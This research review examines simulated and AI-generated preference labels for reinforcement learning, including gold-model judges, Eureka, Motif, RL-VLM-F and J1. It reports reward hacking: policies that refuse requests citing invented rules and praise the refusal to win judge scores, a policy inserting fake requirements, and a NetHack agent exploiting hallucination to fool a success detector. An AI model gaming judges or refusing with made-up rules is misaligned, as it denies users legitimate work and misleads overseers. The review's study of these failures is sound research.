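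With human labels on walking and hopping tasks, agents trained with the three models scored 62, 71 and 84 on average. An agent trained directly on the task's reward also scored 84. The two simpler models did better on some of these tasks with labels from the scripted teacher, while the researchers' new model did well with both teachers. A team that used only scripted labels would therefore have underestimated how much the new model helps when people provide the labels.

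The human and scripted teachers disagreed often on every task. In one example from AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, the human considered which way the robot was heading and the scripted teacher did not. Kim and colleagues concluded that tests with scripted teachers "can generate misleading information".

The evidence has some weaknesses. The people who labelled the segments had also designed the winning model. Another team later excluded AntMaze from its experiments because of a serious bug in the task's software, although the disagreement also appeared outside AntMaze. The walking and hopping scores measured the benchmark's own reward, so a policy that perfectly learned a labeller's slightly different goal would still lose points. Part of the drop with human labels may therefore reflect a different goal rather than worse learning.

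An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), the team that left out AntMaze, found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, they combined Kim and colleagues' reward model with two different algorithms for training the policy. One combination performed similarly with scripted and human labels, but the other did much worse with scripted ones. Their own method, which trains the policy without a reward model, had the best average with either kind of label. Testing with scripted labels alone would therefore have identified the best method but underestimated one of the others. An and colleagues advise against treating the two kinds of labels as interchangeable.

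More recent results show that the gap can also be small. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels across seven datasets. Two datasets for a walking robot account for the whole difference, including one where the score fell from 108 with scripted labels to 91 with human labels. On the other five, the averages were 75.2 with scripted labels and 75.6 with human labels. Because the gap varies widely in size and can even change direction, researchers cannot predict a human result by subtracting a fixed amount from a scripted one.

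### Summed reward and regret

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests one reason people depart from the scripted rule. Suppose a delivery van loses one point for every step it takes and is five steps from its destination. In segment A it drives two steps towards the destination, and in segment B two steps away. Both segments total −2, so a teacher that sums rewards rates them equally, but most people would prefer A.

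The proposed alternative is *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part in the task, then

regret = V(start) − [Σₜ rₜ + V(end)],

where V is the largest total reward that the agent can still earn from a given position. The van starts with V = −5. Segment A ends three steps from the destination, where V = −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Segment B ends seven steps away, where V = −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the difference in regret into the logistic formula gives A a 98% chance of being chosen.

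To compare the two accounts, the researchers collected 1,812 choices from 50 people in a delivery game. They taught the participants the reward function as sums of money, let them drive the van, and excluded anyone who misunderstood the task. Prediction error was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice a participant actually made. Regret is the better account, but neither predicts individual choices well. The participants had learned the reward function a scripted teacher would have used, so a difference in goals is unlikely to explain why they departed from the scripted teacher's rule.

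When the researchers trained reward functions on these human choices, both the regret and summed-reward accounts led to near-optimal driving with enough data, and regret succeeded more often with small samples. A wrong assumption about people thus raised the number of labels needed but did not prevent learning. However, the comparison included a second batch of choices that the researchers had collected specifically to help summed reward, because with the first batch alone it did worse than driving at random.

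Labels based on summed reward can also omit information that the learner needs. Suppose each step of the delivery game earned one point instead of losing one. Two segments of equal length would gain the same amount, so every choice between them would stay the same, but the best policy would now be to drive around forever. The learner cannot tell from the labels which of the two reward functions is correct. Many researchers make every episode of a task equally long, which removes this problem, and the paper suggests that the problem may partly explain the practice. Benchmarks with fixed-length episodes can therefore hide a weakness that would matter in a task that ends when the agent reaches its goal.

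Another option is to train people to judge more like the simulated teacher. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught participants to judge segments by either regret or summed reward. Training in regret produced near-optimal policies more often than a control condition did, but training in summed reward gave comparatively poor results. So even people who could imitate the simulated teacher might not be good teachers.

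### A large model as the gold standard

Most language-model tasks have no reward function that a script can compute, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model to provide the reward. The paper studied how hard developers can train a policy against an imperfect reward before its answers get worse. The effects are small, and measuring them takes more human labels than most teams can afford, so a "gold-standard" reward model supplied the preferences. The researchers trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

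In *over-optimization*, the proxy's score keeps rising, while the gold score rises for a time and then falls. For example, the simplest form of optimization is to write N answers to a question and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. With four answers, the winner will usually be one of the better ones, but with ten thousand, the search is also likely to find a rare answer that the proxy badly overrates.

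*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes a similar decline in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

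Researchers still use simulated teachers because their experiments need so many labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and took every label from a single 70-billion-parameter reward model. Human labels for the largest dataset would have cost $390,000 at $1.30 each, the estimate in Banerjee and colleagues' cost comparison.

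These experiments treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so they can show when a policy exploits the proxy's mistakes but not when it exploits the gold model's. If the proxy learns the gold model's mistakes, a policy that exploits them can raise both scores, and the result will count as an improvement.

### Judges trained on gpt-oss-120b

This appears to have happened in a March 2026 study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Liu, Yu and colleagues asked whether judges that write out their reasoning before scoring are better for training than judges that score directly. Earlier studies had found that reasoning judges do better on fixed benchmarks, but had not systematically tested them as a source of reward.

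The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published. It scored answers to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples. The researchers used these to train judges from Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The direct judges learned to predict the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

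1 − (ŝ − s)²/81,

where s is the gold score and ŝ is the judge's prediction. A prediction three points off earns 0.89, and a badly formatted answer earns −1.

The finished judges then supplied the reward for training three small language models on about 117,000 new requests. Finally, the gold judge scored the resulting policies on 1,000 further requests. Each stage used separate data, but gpt-oss-120b provided the judges' labels, the reasoning they imitated and the final score.

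The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 held-out answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column shows how the gold judge rated the policies after long training.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's rating of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, direct | 87.8 | Low |
| 14 billion, direct, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
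| 4 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 89.3 | High |

Agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers poorly predicted the results of training. The direct judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge more closely than any other judge in the table, yet policies trained with it ended up with low gold scores. Policies trained with direct judges mostly reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their gold scores fell. Larger direct judges delayed this fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

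The judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning succeeded by the usual standard of gold-model experiments. Policies trained with them improved slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly reached high scores from both the training judge and the gold judge. But when the researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, all 100 refused the request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and added text praising the refusal. The gold judge gave full marks to one such answer, which refused to write a short essay about habits that lead to success.

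The researchers had already written warnings about manipulative answers into the gold judge's instructions, because they had seen similar behaviour in early trials. They then rewrote the instructions to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a model compares a system's answers with a baseline's. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, the refusing policy, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general requests. A second policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two parts. It had learned to insert extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these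 as part of the user's request. The policies built on the other two starting models scored lower on this benchmark. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer judges may be harder to fool.

Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. Their results also fit a less favourable explanation, that imitation passed on the gold judge's weaknesses. The gold judge will mark down a policy for exploiting a flaw found only in the judge that trained it, but not for exploiting a flaw the two judges share. In support of this reading, the two versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, at 85.1 and 85.9, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning produced policies that the gold judge rated highly.

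The study used no human raters for its main results, so it does not show how often people would have preferred the refusals. But few people who ask for an essay would give the highest score to a refusal based on an invented reason. The researchers found the failure only because they read the outputs themselves, and a second AI judge would have confirmed the wrong conclusion.

### What simulation is good for

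A simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time. *B-Pref* could give its teacher a 10% error rate and leave everything else the same, which nobody can do with a person. It could also run each experiment ten times and compare the learned behaviour with a known reward. With human teachers the true reward is unknown, so a poor result could come from the algorithm, the labels or the measure of success.

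Simulation can also refute general claims. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed closely with the labeller, but the policies trained against it were not rated highly by the gold judge. This shows that close agreement with the labeller isn't enough to make a judge safe to train against, whether or not gpt-oss-120b resembles a person. It is harder to use simulation to refute a claim about how one particular method would do with people. In An and colleagues' experiments, a method that did poorly with scripted labels did much better with human ones.

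Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) make the best case for simulation in *AlpacaFarm*, because they checked their simulator against people. They prompted language models to imitate crowdworkers at $6 per 1,000 comparisons, about a fiftieth of the human price. They trained and scored models with simulated feedback, repeated the work with human feedback, and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.98 across eleven systems and 0.94 across only the models they had trained themselves. A team that used the simulator to choose a training method would have made nearly the same choice as a team that paid for human labels. The crowdworkers and the simulated raters both preferred longer answers, which may explain some of this agreement.

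The project also found that a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of human raters 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%). But policies trained and scored with that prompt showed no over-optimization, whereas policies trained and scored with human feedback improved and then got worse. A developer who relied on the GPT-4 simulation would have kept training for too long.

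Training on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not cause over-optimization, probably because the labels varied much less than people's, which made the reward model more accurate and harder to exploit. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the single prompt with 13 simulated raters and reversed a quarter of the labels at random, over-optimization appeared, as it had with people.

The more realistic simulator produced worse training labels. Human raters preferred the policy trained on its noisy labels to a fixed reference model 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the model before preference training, 50% for a policy trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 55% for one trained on human labels. A simulator that reproduces human inconsistency is useful for studying methods, but training a model for actual use requires accurate labels, so a simulator's success in one of these uses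 is weak evidence that it will succeed in the other.

Checking the final result with people can cost little, even when training on human labels would be expensive. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on 805 requests. At that rate, having people check one policy on all 1,000 test requests in the gpt-oss-120b study would cost about $300. By comparison, training one policy with a reasoning judge in that study used 64 data-centre GPUs for about five days.

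## Eureka, Motif and RL-VLM-F: AI rewards for robots and games

A simulated teacher takes its labels from a reward function that someone has already written, and writing one is hard. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Several teams have therefore tested whether a general-purpose AI model could supply the reward for simulated robots and video games. They differ in how much they rely on the program that measures success.

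### Eureka's search for a reward program

Eureka gives GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, a short description of a task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available variables, such as the position of each fingertip. GPT-4 then writes a reward function in Python. The function might include one term for turning an object towards the goal and another for keeping the fingers close to the object.

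Each task also comes with a *fitness function* F, a program that measures success. For a running humanoid, F is forward progress. For most tasks with robot hands, it is 1 if the hands have done the job and 0 if they haven't. Training directly on F often fails, because a hand that moves at random almost never opens a bottle and so gets 0 every time. A good reward program gives credit for partial progress. Eureka looks for a program R such that a policy trained on R scores well on F:

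1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs.
2. The system trains a policy on each program and measures it with F.
3. It picks the program whose policy has the highest F.
4. A script summarizes that policy's training, listing how F and each term of the reward changed over time.
5. GPT-4 reads the winning program and the summary, and writes 16 new versions.

After five rounds, the system returns the best program from any round. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task and used the best result, so each final program came from up to 400 candidates. GPT-4 wrote every candidate, but the searches used F to choose among them and guide the revisions, and Ma and colleagues used F again to score the final program.

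### What selection adds

Suppose each of GPT-4's programs has a 1% chance of beating an expert's. If the programs are independent, the best of 16 has a 1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 15% chance, and the best of 400 has a 98% chance. The improvement comes from having an oracle that can identify the good program, since GPT-4 is equally good at writing rewards in each case. Eureka's candidates are not independent, because later ones build on earlier winners, but selection works the same way.

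How much of this gain carries over to the target depends on how closely F tracks the target. Suppose that F and people's judgments of the resulting behaviour both follow a normal distribution across programs, with correlation ρ. If the best of N programs by F is m standard deviations above average on F, it will on average be ρm standard deviations above average in people's judgment. For 400 programs, m is about 3, so if ρ is 0.5, the best program by F will on average be only about 1.5 standard deviations above average in people's judgment. Writing 400 programs is no better than writing one unless there is some way to compare them, such as F.

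A candidate may also win because of a lucky training run, since each gets only one. Ma and colleagues guard against this by training five new policies on the final program and averaging their scores. As with double dipping, fresh data remove most of the benefit of luck but don't correct any error in F itself. Each run's score is the highest F among ten checkpoints, which inflates the results of every method in the comparison.

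### The comparison with experts

The test covered 29 tasks, nine with various robots and 20 with a pair of robot hands. Eureka competed against the reward functions that came with the benchmarks, written by the researchers who designed the tasks. F has different units on different tasks, so Ma and colleagues used a *human-normalized score*:

(Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|.

"Sparse" is the result of training directly on F. If that gives 2, the expert reward gives 6 and Eureka gives 8, the normalized score is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5. A score of 0 means no better than training on F, and 1 means equal to the expert reward. The ratio becomes unstable when the expert reward barely improves on training on F. If the expert reward gave only 2.1, the same Eureka result would score 60. The researchers therefore limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, and found a mean improvement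 of 52% over the expert rewards. The lower limit also means that a reward much worse than training on F gets the same score as one that equals it.

Eureka reports as its headline result that it outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks (24 of 29). That figure includes ties, since the detailed results count tasks where it "exceeds or performs on par" with the human reward.

Ma and colleagues do not report how many versions of each reward the experts tried. The benchmark designers presumably tried several, but there is no sign that they trained 400 policies per task and kept the one with the highest F. A fair comparison would give the experts as many attempts as GPT-4, with the same feedback after each. The experts did have one advantage, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit their rewards.

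After the first round, when Eureka had already used F to pick the best of 16 programs, its average was still below the expert level on both groups of tasks. It passed that level in later rounds. Selection alone does not explain the rise, because two rounds of 16 programs gave better results than 32 first attempts. F supplies only part of the useful feedback. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the values of F, without the rest of the training summary, the average normalized score on the nine robot tasks fell by 28.6%.

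F can make up for a faulty instruction. In the official description of the DoorOpenInward task, the hands must close an open door, but F appears to count an open door as a success. A program that followed that description would score badly and drop out of the search. Without F, the mistake would remain until someone watched the robot.

Eureka's result is not circular, since the search could have failed, and it did fall short on five tasks. It is good evidence that GPT-4 can find reward programs when a success measure guides it. This is valuable because measuring success is often easier than teaching it. The researchers used the method to train a simulated hand to spin a pen for many cycles in a row, which they describe as a first. But calling this human-level reward design suggests that GPT-4 could do an expert's job on a new task, where the expert may have no F.

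### A person in place of F

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want and may not exist for open-ended tasks. In one experiment, they replaced feedback from F with comments from a person. GPT-4 wrote one reward program per round for a running humanoid, and the person commented on the result in everyday language. Twenty unaffiliated students then watched videos of this runner and the best runner from the original search, in random order. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human comments, although it was slower. The other runner had been selected using F, which measured only forward speed on this task and not the gait that the students could see.

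The study is small, with one task and one pair of videos, but it supports the claim that GPT-4 can turn a person's comments into reward code whose results people like, which would hold even on a task with no metric. The claim to do so "without any human intervention" would fail on such a task because a person would have to take the place of F. A person can comment on one program per round but could hardly compare 400. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues started the search from an expert's reward and improved on it in every task they tried, but F still selected the winner.

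### Motif's rewards from game messages

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) kept the success measure more separate from the reward. It used NetHack, a difficult video game in which a player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects treasure. The game displays a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10–20% of screens. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compared pairs of these messages without seeing any scores and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither.

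The researchers fitted a reward model to labels on 500,000 pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss. When Llama 2 had no preference, the loss was

−½ log P(A preferred to B) − ½ log P(B preferred to A),

which is smallest when the two messages have equal rewards. They then set the lower half of the rewards to zero and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that game. The second "The door opens." therefore earns an eighth as much as the first, which discourages the agent from opening and shutting the same door.

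An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that this reward helps because it encourages steps that lead to later progress. For example, opening a door earns no points, but it lets the agent reach places where it can earn some. Since the game score was not used to produce the labels, it provides an independent test of them.

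The score still had some influence, because the researchers' default prompt told Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximize the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". When the researchers left out that sentence, the resulting agent still played well, though not as well as with it.

Less obviously, the score also influenced which events the reward model learned about, because the observations came from agents trained for up to a billion steps to maximize it. In each of ten runs, 100 games were recorded after every 100 million steps. Llama 2 could not tell which games had gone well, so the data did not reveal the ranking. But a message can be labeled only if an agent gets far enough into the game to trigger it, and training on the score helped the agents do that.

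Klissarov and colleagues tested how much this mattered by removing pairs that contained an observation from a high-scoring game. Excluding games above 700 points made little difference, but excluding those above 400 ruined the result. The lower cutoff left only a few tens of thousands of pairs, so the cause could be weaker play or less data. The agents in this test also received the game score as part of their reward, which may have hidden some of the damage. A cleaner test would use observations from agents never trained on the score, or from recordings of human play.

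The claim that still holds without a metric is that a language model's general knowledge can guide an agent, provided the environment describes events in words and someone can supply varied observations. The researchers' steering experiments support this claim. With a prompt for gold, the agent collected 106% more than with a neutral prompt, and with a prompt for combat, it killed 150% more monsters. A team could give such instructions in a game with no score, but it would need another way to check how well the agent had followed them.

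A game score is also not always a good guide to whether an agent behaves as people would expect. Agents trained on the NetHack score killed their own pet in 99.4% of games, because this earns points and stops the pet from killing monsters that the agent could have killed. With Motif's reward alone, the rate was 33.4%, although it varied widely between runs. Most human players would spare the pet, so on this point the Motif agent, which also scored higher, behaved more like them.

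### The hallucinated Oracle

One NetHack task asks the agent to find the Oracle, which here means a character who lives more than five levels down in the dungeon, not a source of labels. A program gives a reward of 50 when the agent reaches her. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations, but agents trained on both Motif's reward and the task reward succeeded about 30% of the time.

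Klissarov and colleagues examined how the agent played and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, then killed it and ate the corpse, which made the agent hallucinate. Hallucination makes monsters look like other characters in the game. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle. The success detector checked only the nearby character's appearance, so it marked the task complete.

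The detector was an oracle in the same sense as unit tests and answer keys, but nearly every success it recorded was false. It had probably been accurate in ordinary play, where few agents would hallucinate beside a monster and leave it alone. Training against the detector made this rare case common. A program can therefore fail in the same way as the judges trained on gpt-oss-120b.

Agents trained on the task reward alone did not discover the trick. With Motif's reward, the agent learned to fight and survive, and it then used those skills to exploit the detector. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, in which two rewards that work acceptably on their own produce unwanted behaviour together. With a reworded prompt that meant almost the same thing, the agent went down the dungeon to find the real Oracle.

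The researchers then changed the detector to reject any success during a hallucination. Motif still solved the task, but less often. The method's ability was therefore partly real, but no one could have determined how much from the first success rate. The new detector excludes only the trick the researchers had seen.

### RL-VLM-F's labels from images

Few robots produce text describing events as NetHack does, so *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares images of the scene using a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. A person supplies a short goal, such as "to open the drawer". During training, the system stores images, draws random pairs and prompts the model to pick the image closer to the goal. It fits a reward model to these choices, recalculates the rewards for past experience and continues training the policy.

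The model labels each pair of images using two prompts. The first asks it to describe both images and any difference in how well they achieve the goal. The second includes that description and asks for 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the description is inconclusive or reports no difference. Using a single prompt lowered success on three of four tasks.

Wang and colleagues discard the pairs labelled −1 (no preference), whereas Motif treats them as ties. Accuracy therefore depends on whether the discarded pairs are counted. Suppose a model labels 50 of 100 pairs correctly, gets 20 wrong and has no preference on 30. It is right on 50% of all pairs, which reflects how well it can judge what it sees, but the labels that reach the reward model are 71% correct. The discarded pairs tend to show similar scenes, so the reward model also gets less guidance about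 small steps towards the goal.

The researchers checked the labels against preferences computed from the simulator's reward. They sorted the image pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in progress. On all seven tasks the model gave more correct labels than incorrect ones, and it was generally more accurate when the difference was larger. The researchers did not use this check in training, so the simulator's reward served here only to measure the accuracy of the labels.

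For comparison, the researchers also used the simulator as a scripted teacher. Policies trained on the vision-language model's labels matched or beat those trained on the simulator's labels on six of seven tasks, and did better on a task in which a robot sweeps a cube into a hole. The researchers had expected the simulator's labels to set an upper limit on performance. They suspect the benchmark's reward was at fault because it also gave credit for grasping the cube, which the task does not require. They could see the difference only because they scored the policies by whether the cube reached the hole. If they had used the reward that produced the simulator's labels, a policy that swept the cube without grasping it could have looked worse.

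The remaining task, folding a cloth, involved a small amount of oracle selection. Google's Gemini-Pro gave poor results, so Wang and colleagues switched to OpenAI's GPT-4V. Choosing between two models leaves far less room for selection than choosing among 400 programs, and the paper discloses the switch. But a team without a simulator score would have had to look at the folded cloth to discover that the results were poor.

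The paper describes the method as working "without the need for human supervision", which is accurate for the preference labels. On the three tasks with a robot arm, however, the researchers made the robot transparent in the images, adjusted the camera and started the gripper near the object. The reward model took images as input, but the policy received exact positions from the simulator.

Much of the claim would still hold without a metric, as long as success is visible. A vision-language model can compare pictures of a drawer without a program that measures how far the drawer has opened, and a person can check the final policy by watching the robot. The case is weaker for goals that a picture does not show, such as how hard a gripper squeezes a piece of fruit.

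### Choosing an annotator with labelled pairs

The switch to GPT-4V came after a failure, whereas in *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose their annotator before training. For each of ten tasks, including four in Minecraft, they assembled 100 labeled pairs of images. In half the pairs, the second image showed an improvement. They call the labels "pseudo ground truth" but do not explain how they obtained them. They tested eight vision-language models and two simpler image-and-text models on these pairs, trying several prompts with four of the models.

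Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and the researchers report an accuracy of at least 70% on every task. That figure combines results from different prompts. With the prompt they then used for training, accuracy was 58% on a task that involves moving a glass of water. With only 100 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about eight to ten points, and the best score among several models and prompts will tend to be partly due to luck.

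The training method uses a reward model like the one in RL-VLM-F and adds a second. The second model compares the current image with one from 16 steps earlier and rewards the agent for progress. This helps when no single position is closest to the goal, such as when an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring.

Chen and colleagues trained policies with labels from several annotators. The table compares Gemini with Phi-3.5, a much smaller open model, using the prompts from the training runs.

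| Task | Gemini: correct labels | Gemini: policy success | Phi-3.5: correct labels | Phi-3.5: policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a ball into a goal | 73% | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 84% | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| Move a glass of water | 58% | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| Milk a cow (Minecraft) | 78% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| Hunt a cow (Minecraft) | 76% | 52% | 66% | 37% |

Labels that were barely better than guessing led to perfect success on the first two tasks. One possible reason is that the researchers report success at the best checkpoint, with five evaluation episodes in each of three runs. A policy that succeeds half the time throughout training has only a 3% chance of five successes in five episodes at any one checkpoint, but a 47% chance of achieving this at least once across 20 independent checkpoints. If the same episodes both select the checkpoint and supply its score,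 an unreliable policy can look perfect. Results on the easier tasks are therefore weak evidence about which annotator is better.

The differences between the methods are clearer on the Minecraft tasks. On the cow-milking task, the new method reached 95%, compared with 50% for RL-VLM-F with the same annotator and 38% for a hand-written reward. All the figures come from best checkpoints, so checkpoint selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

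On a task with no metric, a team could still choose an annotator this way if people labelled the 100 pairs. The team could not use a success detector to find the best checkpoint, so it would have to set a stopping rule in advance or have people compare the checkpoints.

### Reward shaping with labels near chance

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, report that labels can help even when they are no better than chance. They keep the task's true reward, which is 1 for each step in which the object is at its goal and 0 otherwise, and use a vision-language model only to speed up learning. From the model's preferences they learn a *potential* Φ(s), an estimate of how promising each situation s is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

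γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount that training applies to later rewards. The potential is zero at the end of an episode. Suppose there is no discount and an agent passes through situations with potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 before the episode ends. Its extra rewards are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.7, which add up to −0.2. Any other route from the same start gives the same total, because each potential along the way is added once and subtracted once. With discounting, the total is still −Φ(start). The extra reward therefore cannot change which policy is best, however wrong the labels are, though it can change how quickly the agent finds that policy.

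This protection allowed Müller and Kudenko to use small, inexpensive models. They checked the labels on 10,000 comparisons for each of seven tasks and found accuracies between 47.7% and 75.3%, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same position. One model preferred the second image at least 80% of the time, even though the researchers had shown every pair in both orders. The labels for opening a drawer and opening a door were slightly less accurate than the 49.5% baseline, yet the agents still learned both tasks a little faster than with the true reward alone. Adding RL-VLM-F's reward directly to the true one, without the protection, interfered with learning on three of the five other tasks.

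A control experiment suggests that the poor labels did not necessarily contain useful information. Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program whose labels were correct a fixed share of the time, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on the door task. Agents whose labels were all wrong tended to start more slowly than agents with only the true reward, but eventually did better. The researchers suggest that the extra reward may encourage exploration even when it points the wrong way. A small gain over the true reward alone is therefore not evidence that a judge's labels are accurate. More accurate labels did help, with clear benefits starting at about 60% accuracy.

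Training can tolerate bad labels only because a program checks for success at every step. Without the true reward, the agent would receive only the extra reward. The total extra reward from a given start is the same for every policy, so training would not favor opening the door over leaving it shut.

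## J1 and other judges trained on checkable answers

To compare pictures of drawers and cows, the researchers used general-purpose models without further training. Other teams train a model specifically to judge, which requires many comparisons with a known right answer. People could supply these, or a stronger model could, as gpt-oss-120b did. A third option is to create pairs of responses in which one is better by design. The judge picks a response, a program checks whether it picked the intended winner, and the result is the reward. This can turn even a request for travel advice into a task with a verifiable reward.

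### How J1 learns to judge

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 22,000 such pairs. About 5,000 start from a problem in MATH, a collection of mathematics problems with an answer key. A language model writes several solutions, and one that reaches the wrong final answer becomes the rejected response. The other 17,000 start from requests that people had typed into a chatbot. These have no answer key, so a language model writes a "noisy" variant of the request and answers it, and that answer becomes the rejected response to the original request.

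The judge reads the request and both responses, writes out its reasoning and names a winner. It gets a reward of 1 for naming the intended winner and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples five judgments of the same pair and compares each reward with the group's average. If three of the five are right, the average is 0.6, so training makes the right judgments (0.4 above average) more likely and the wrong ones (0.6 below) less likely. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the judge learns nothing from the pair. No one grades the reasoning, so training encourages whatever reasoning tends to come before a correct verdict. The trained judges often list criteria, write their own reference answer and compare the responses with it.

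The researchers put both orders of every pair in the same training batch to discourage the judge from favouring a position. They also tried a stricter reward, which is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first response and one that guesses at random both average 0.5 under the simple reward, but under the strict reward the first averages 0 and the second 0.25. Another version of J1 avoids the problem by scoring each response separately from 0 to 10, and it earns its reward when the intended winner gets the higher score.

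### Where the benchmark labels come from

Only one of J1's test sets, PPE Preference, consists of ordinary human preferences. It is one of two parts of PPE, a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). It contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see replies from two anonymous models and choose the better one. For the other part, PPE Correctness, the researchers had a model answer each question 32 times and labelled the answers with an answer key, unit tests or another automatic check.

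*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) also took labels from answer keys and automatic checkers. It contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so a judge cannot succeed by recognizing a stronger model's style.

In *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), most labels follow from how the researchers made or chose the pairs, although people checked them. The Reasoning section pairs correct code with buggy code, and correct mathematics with a model's wrong solution. In the Safety section, the better response refuses a dangerous request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming. Most pairs in the Chat section compare a strong model's response with a weaker model's.

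Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used answer keys and unit tests for more than half of the prompts in *RM-Bench*. For the rest, they planted factual errors or contrasted suitable and unsuitable refusals. In one example, changing a single word makes Schrödinger's cat an illustration of quantum entanglement instead of superposition. One reward model scored the correct text 4.48, the wrong text 4.47, and a longer wrong text 4.66. The last test set, FollowBenchEval, has 205 pairs of responses and tests whether a judge can tell which one obeys the prompt's constraints, such as a word limit.

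The table shows accuracy before and after J1's training. On the two benchmarks with an asterisk, a pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25% instead of 50%.

| Benchmark | Main source of labels | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | Votes by users | 56.4% → 60.3% | 65.9% → 66.3% |
| PPE Correctness | Answer keys and programs | 54.7% → 59.2% | 65.7% → 72.9% |
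| JudgeBench* | Answer keys and programs | 32.3% → 42.0% | 48.6% → 60.0% |
| RM-Bench | Answer keys, programs and planted errors | 54.0% → 73.4% | 69.5% → 82.7% |
| RewardBench | Constructed pairs | 69.5% → 85.7% | 85.4% → 93.3% |
| FollowBenchEval* | Constraints in the prompt | 30.2% → 48.3% | 52.2% → 69.3% |

The larger judge gained 7.2 points on PPE's answer keys and 0.4 points on its human votes. J1's test used about 10,200 of the votes, so each score on them has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, and the gain of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. The smaller judge gained nearly as much on votes (3.9 points) as on answer keys (4.5 points). J1's training can therefore teach a weak judge skills that people care about, but the larger model presumably had most of them already.

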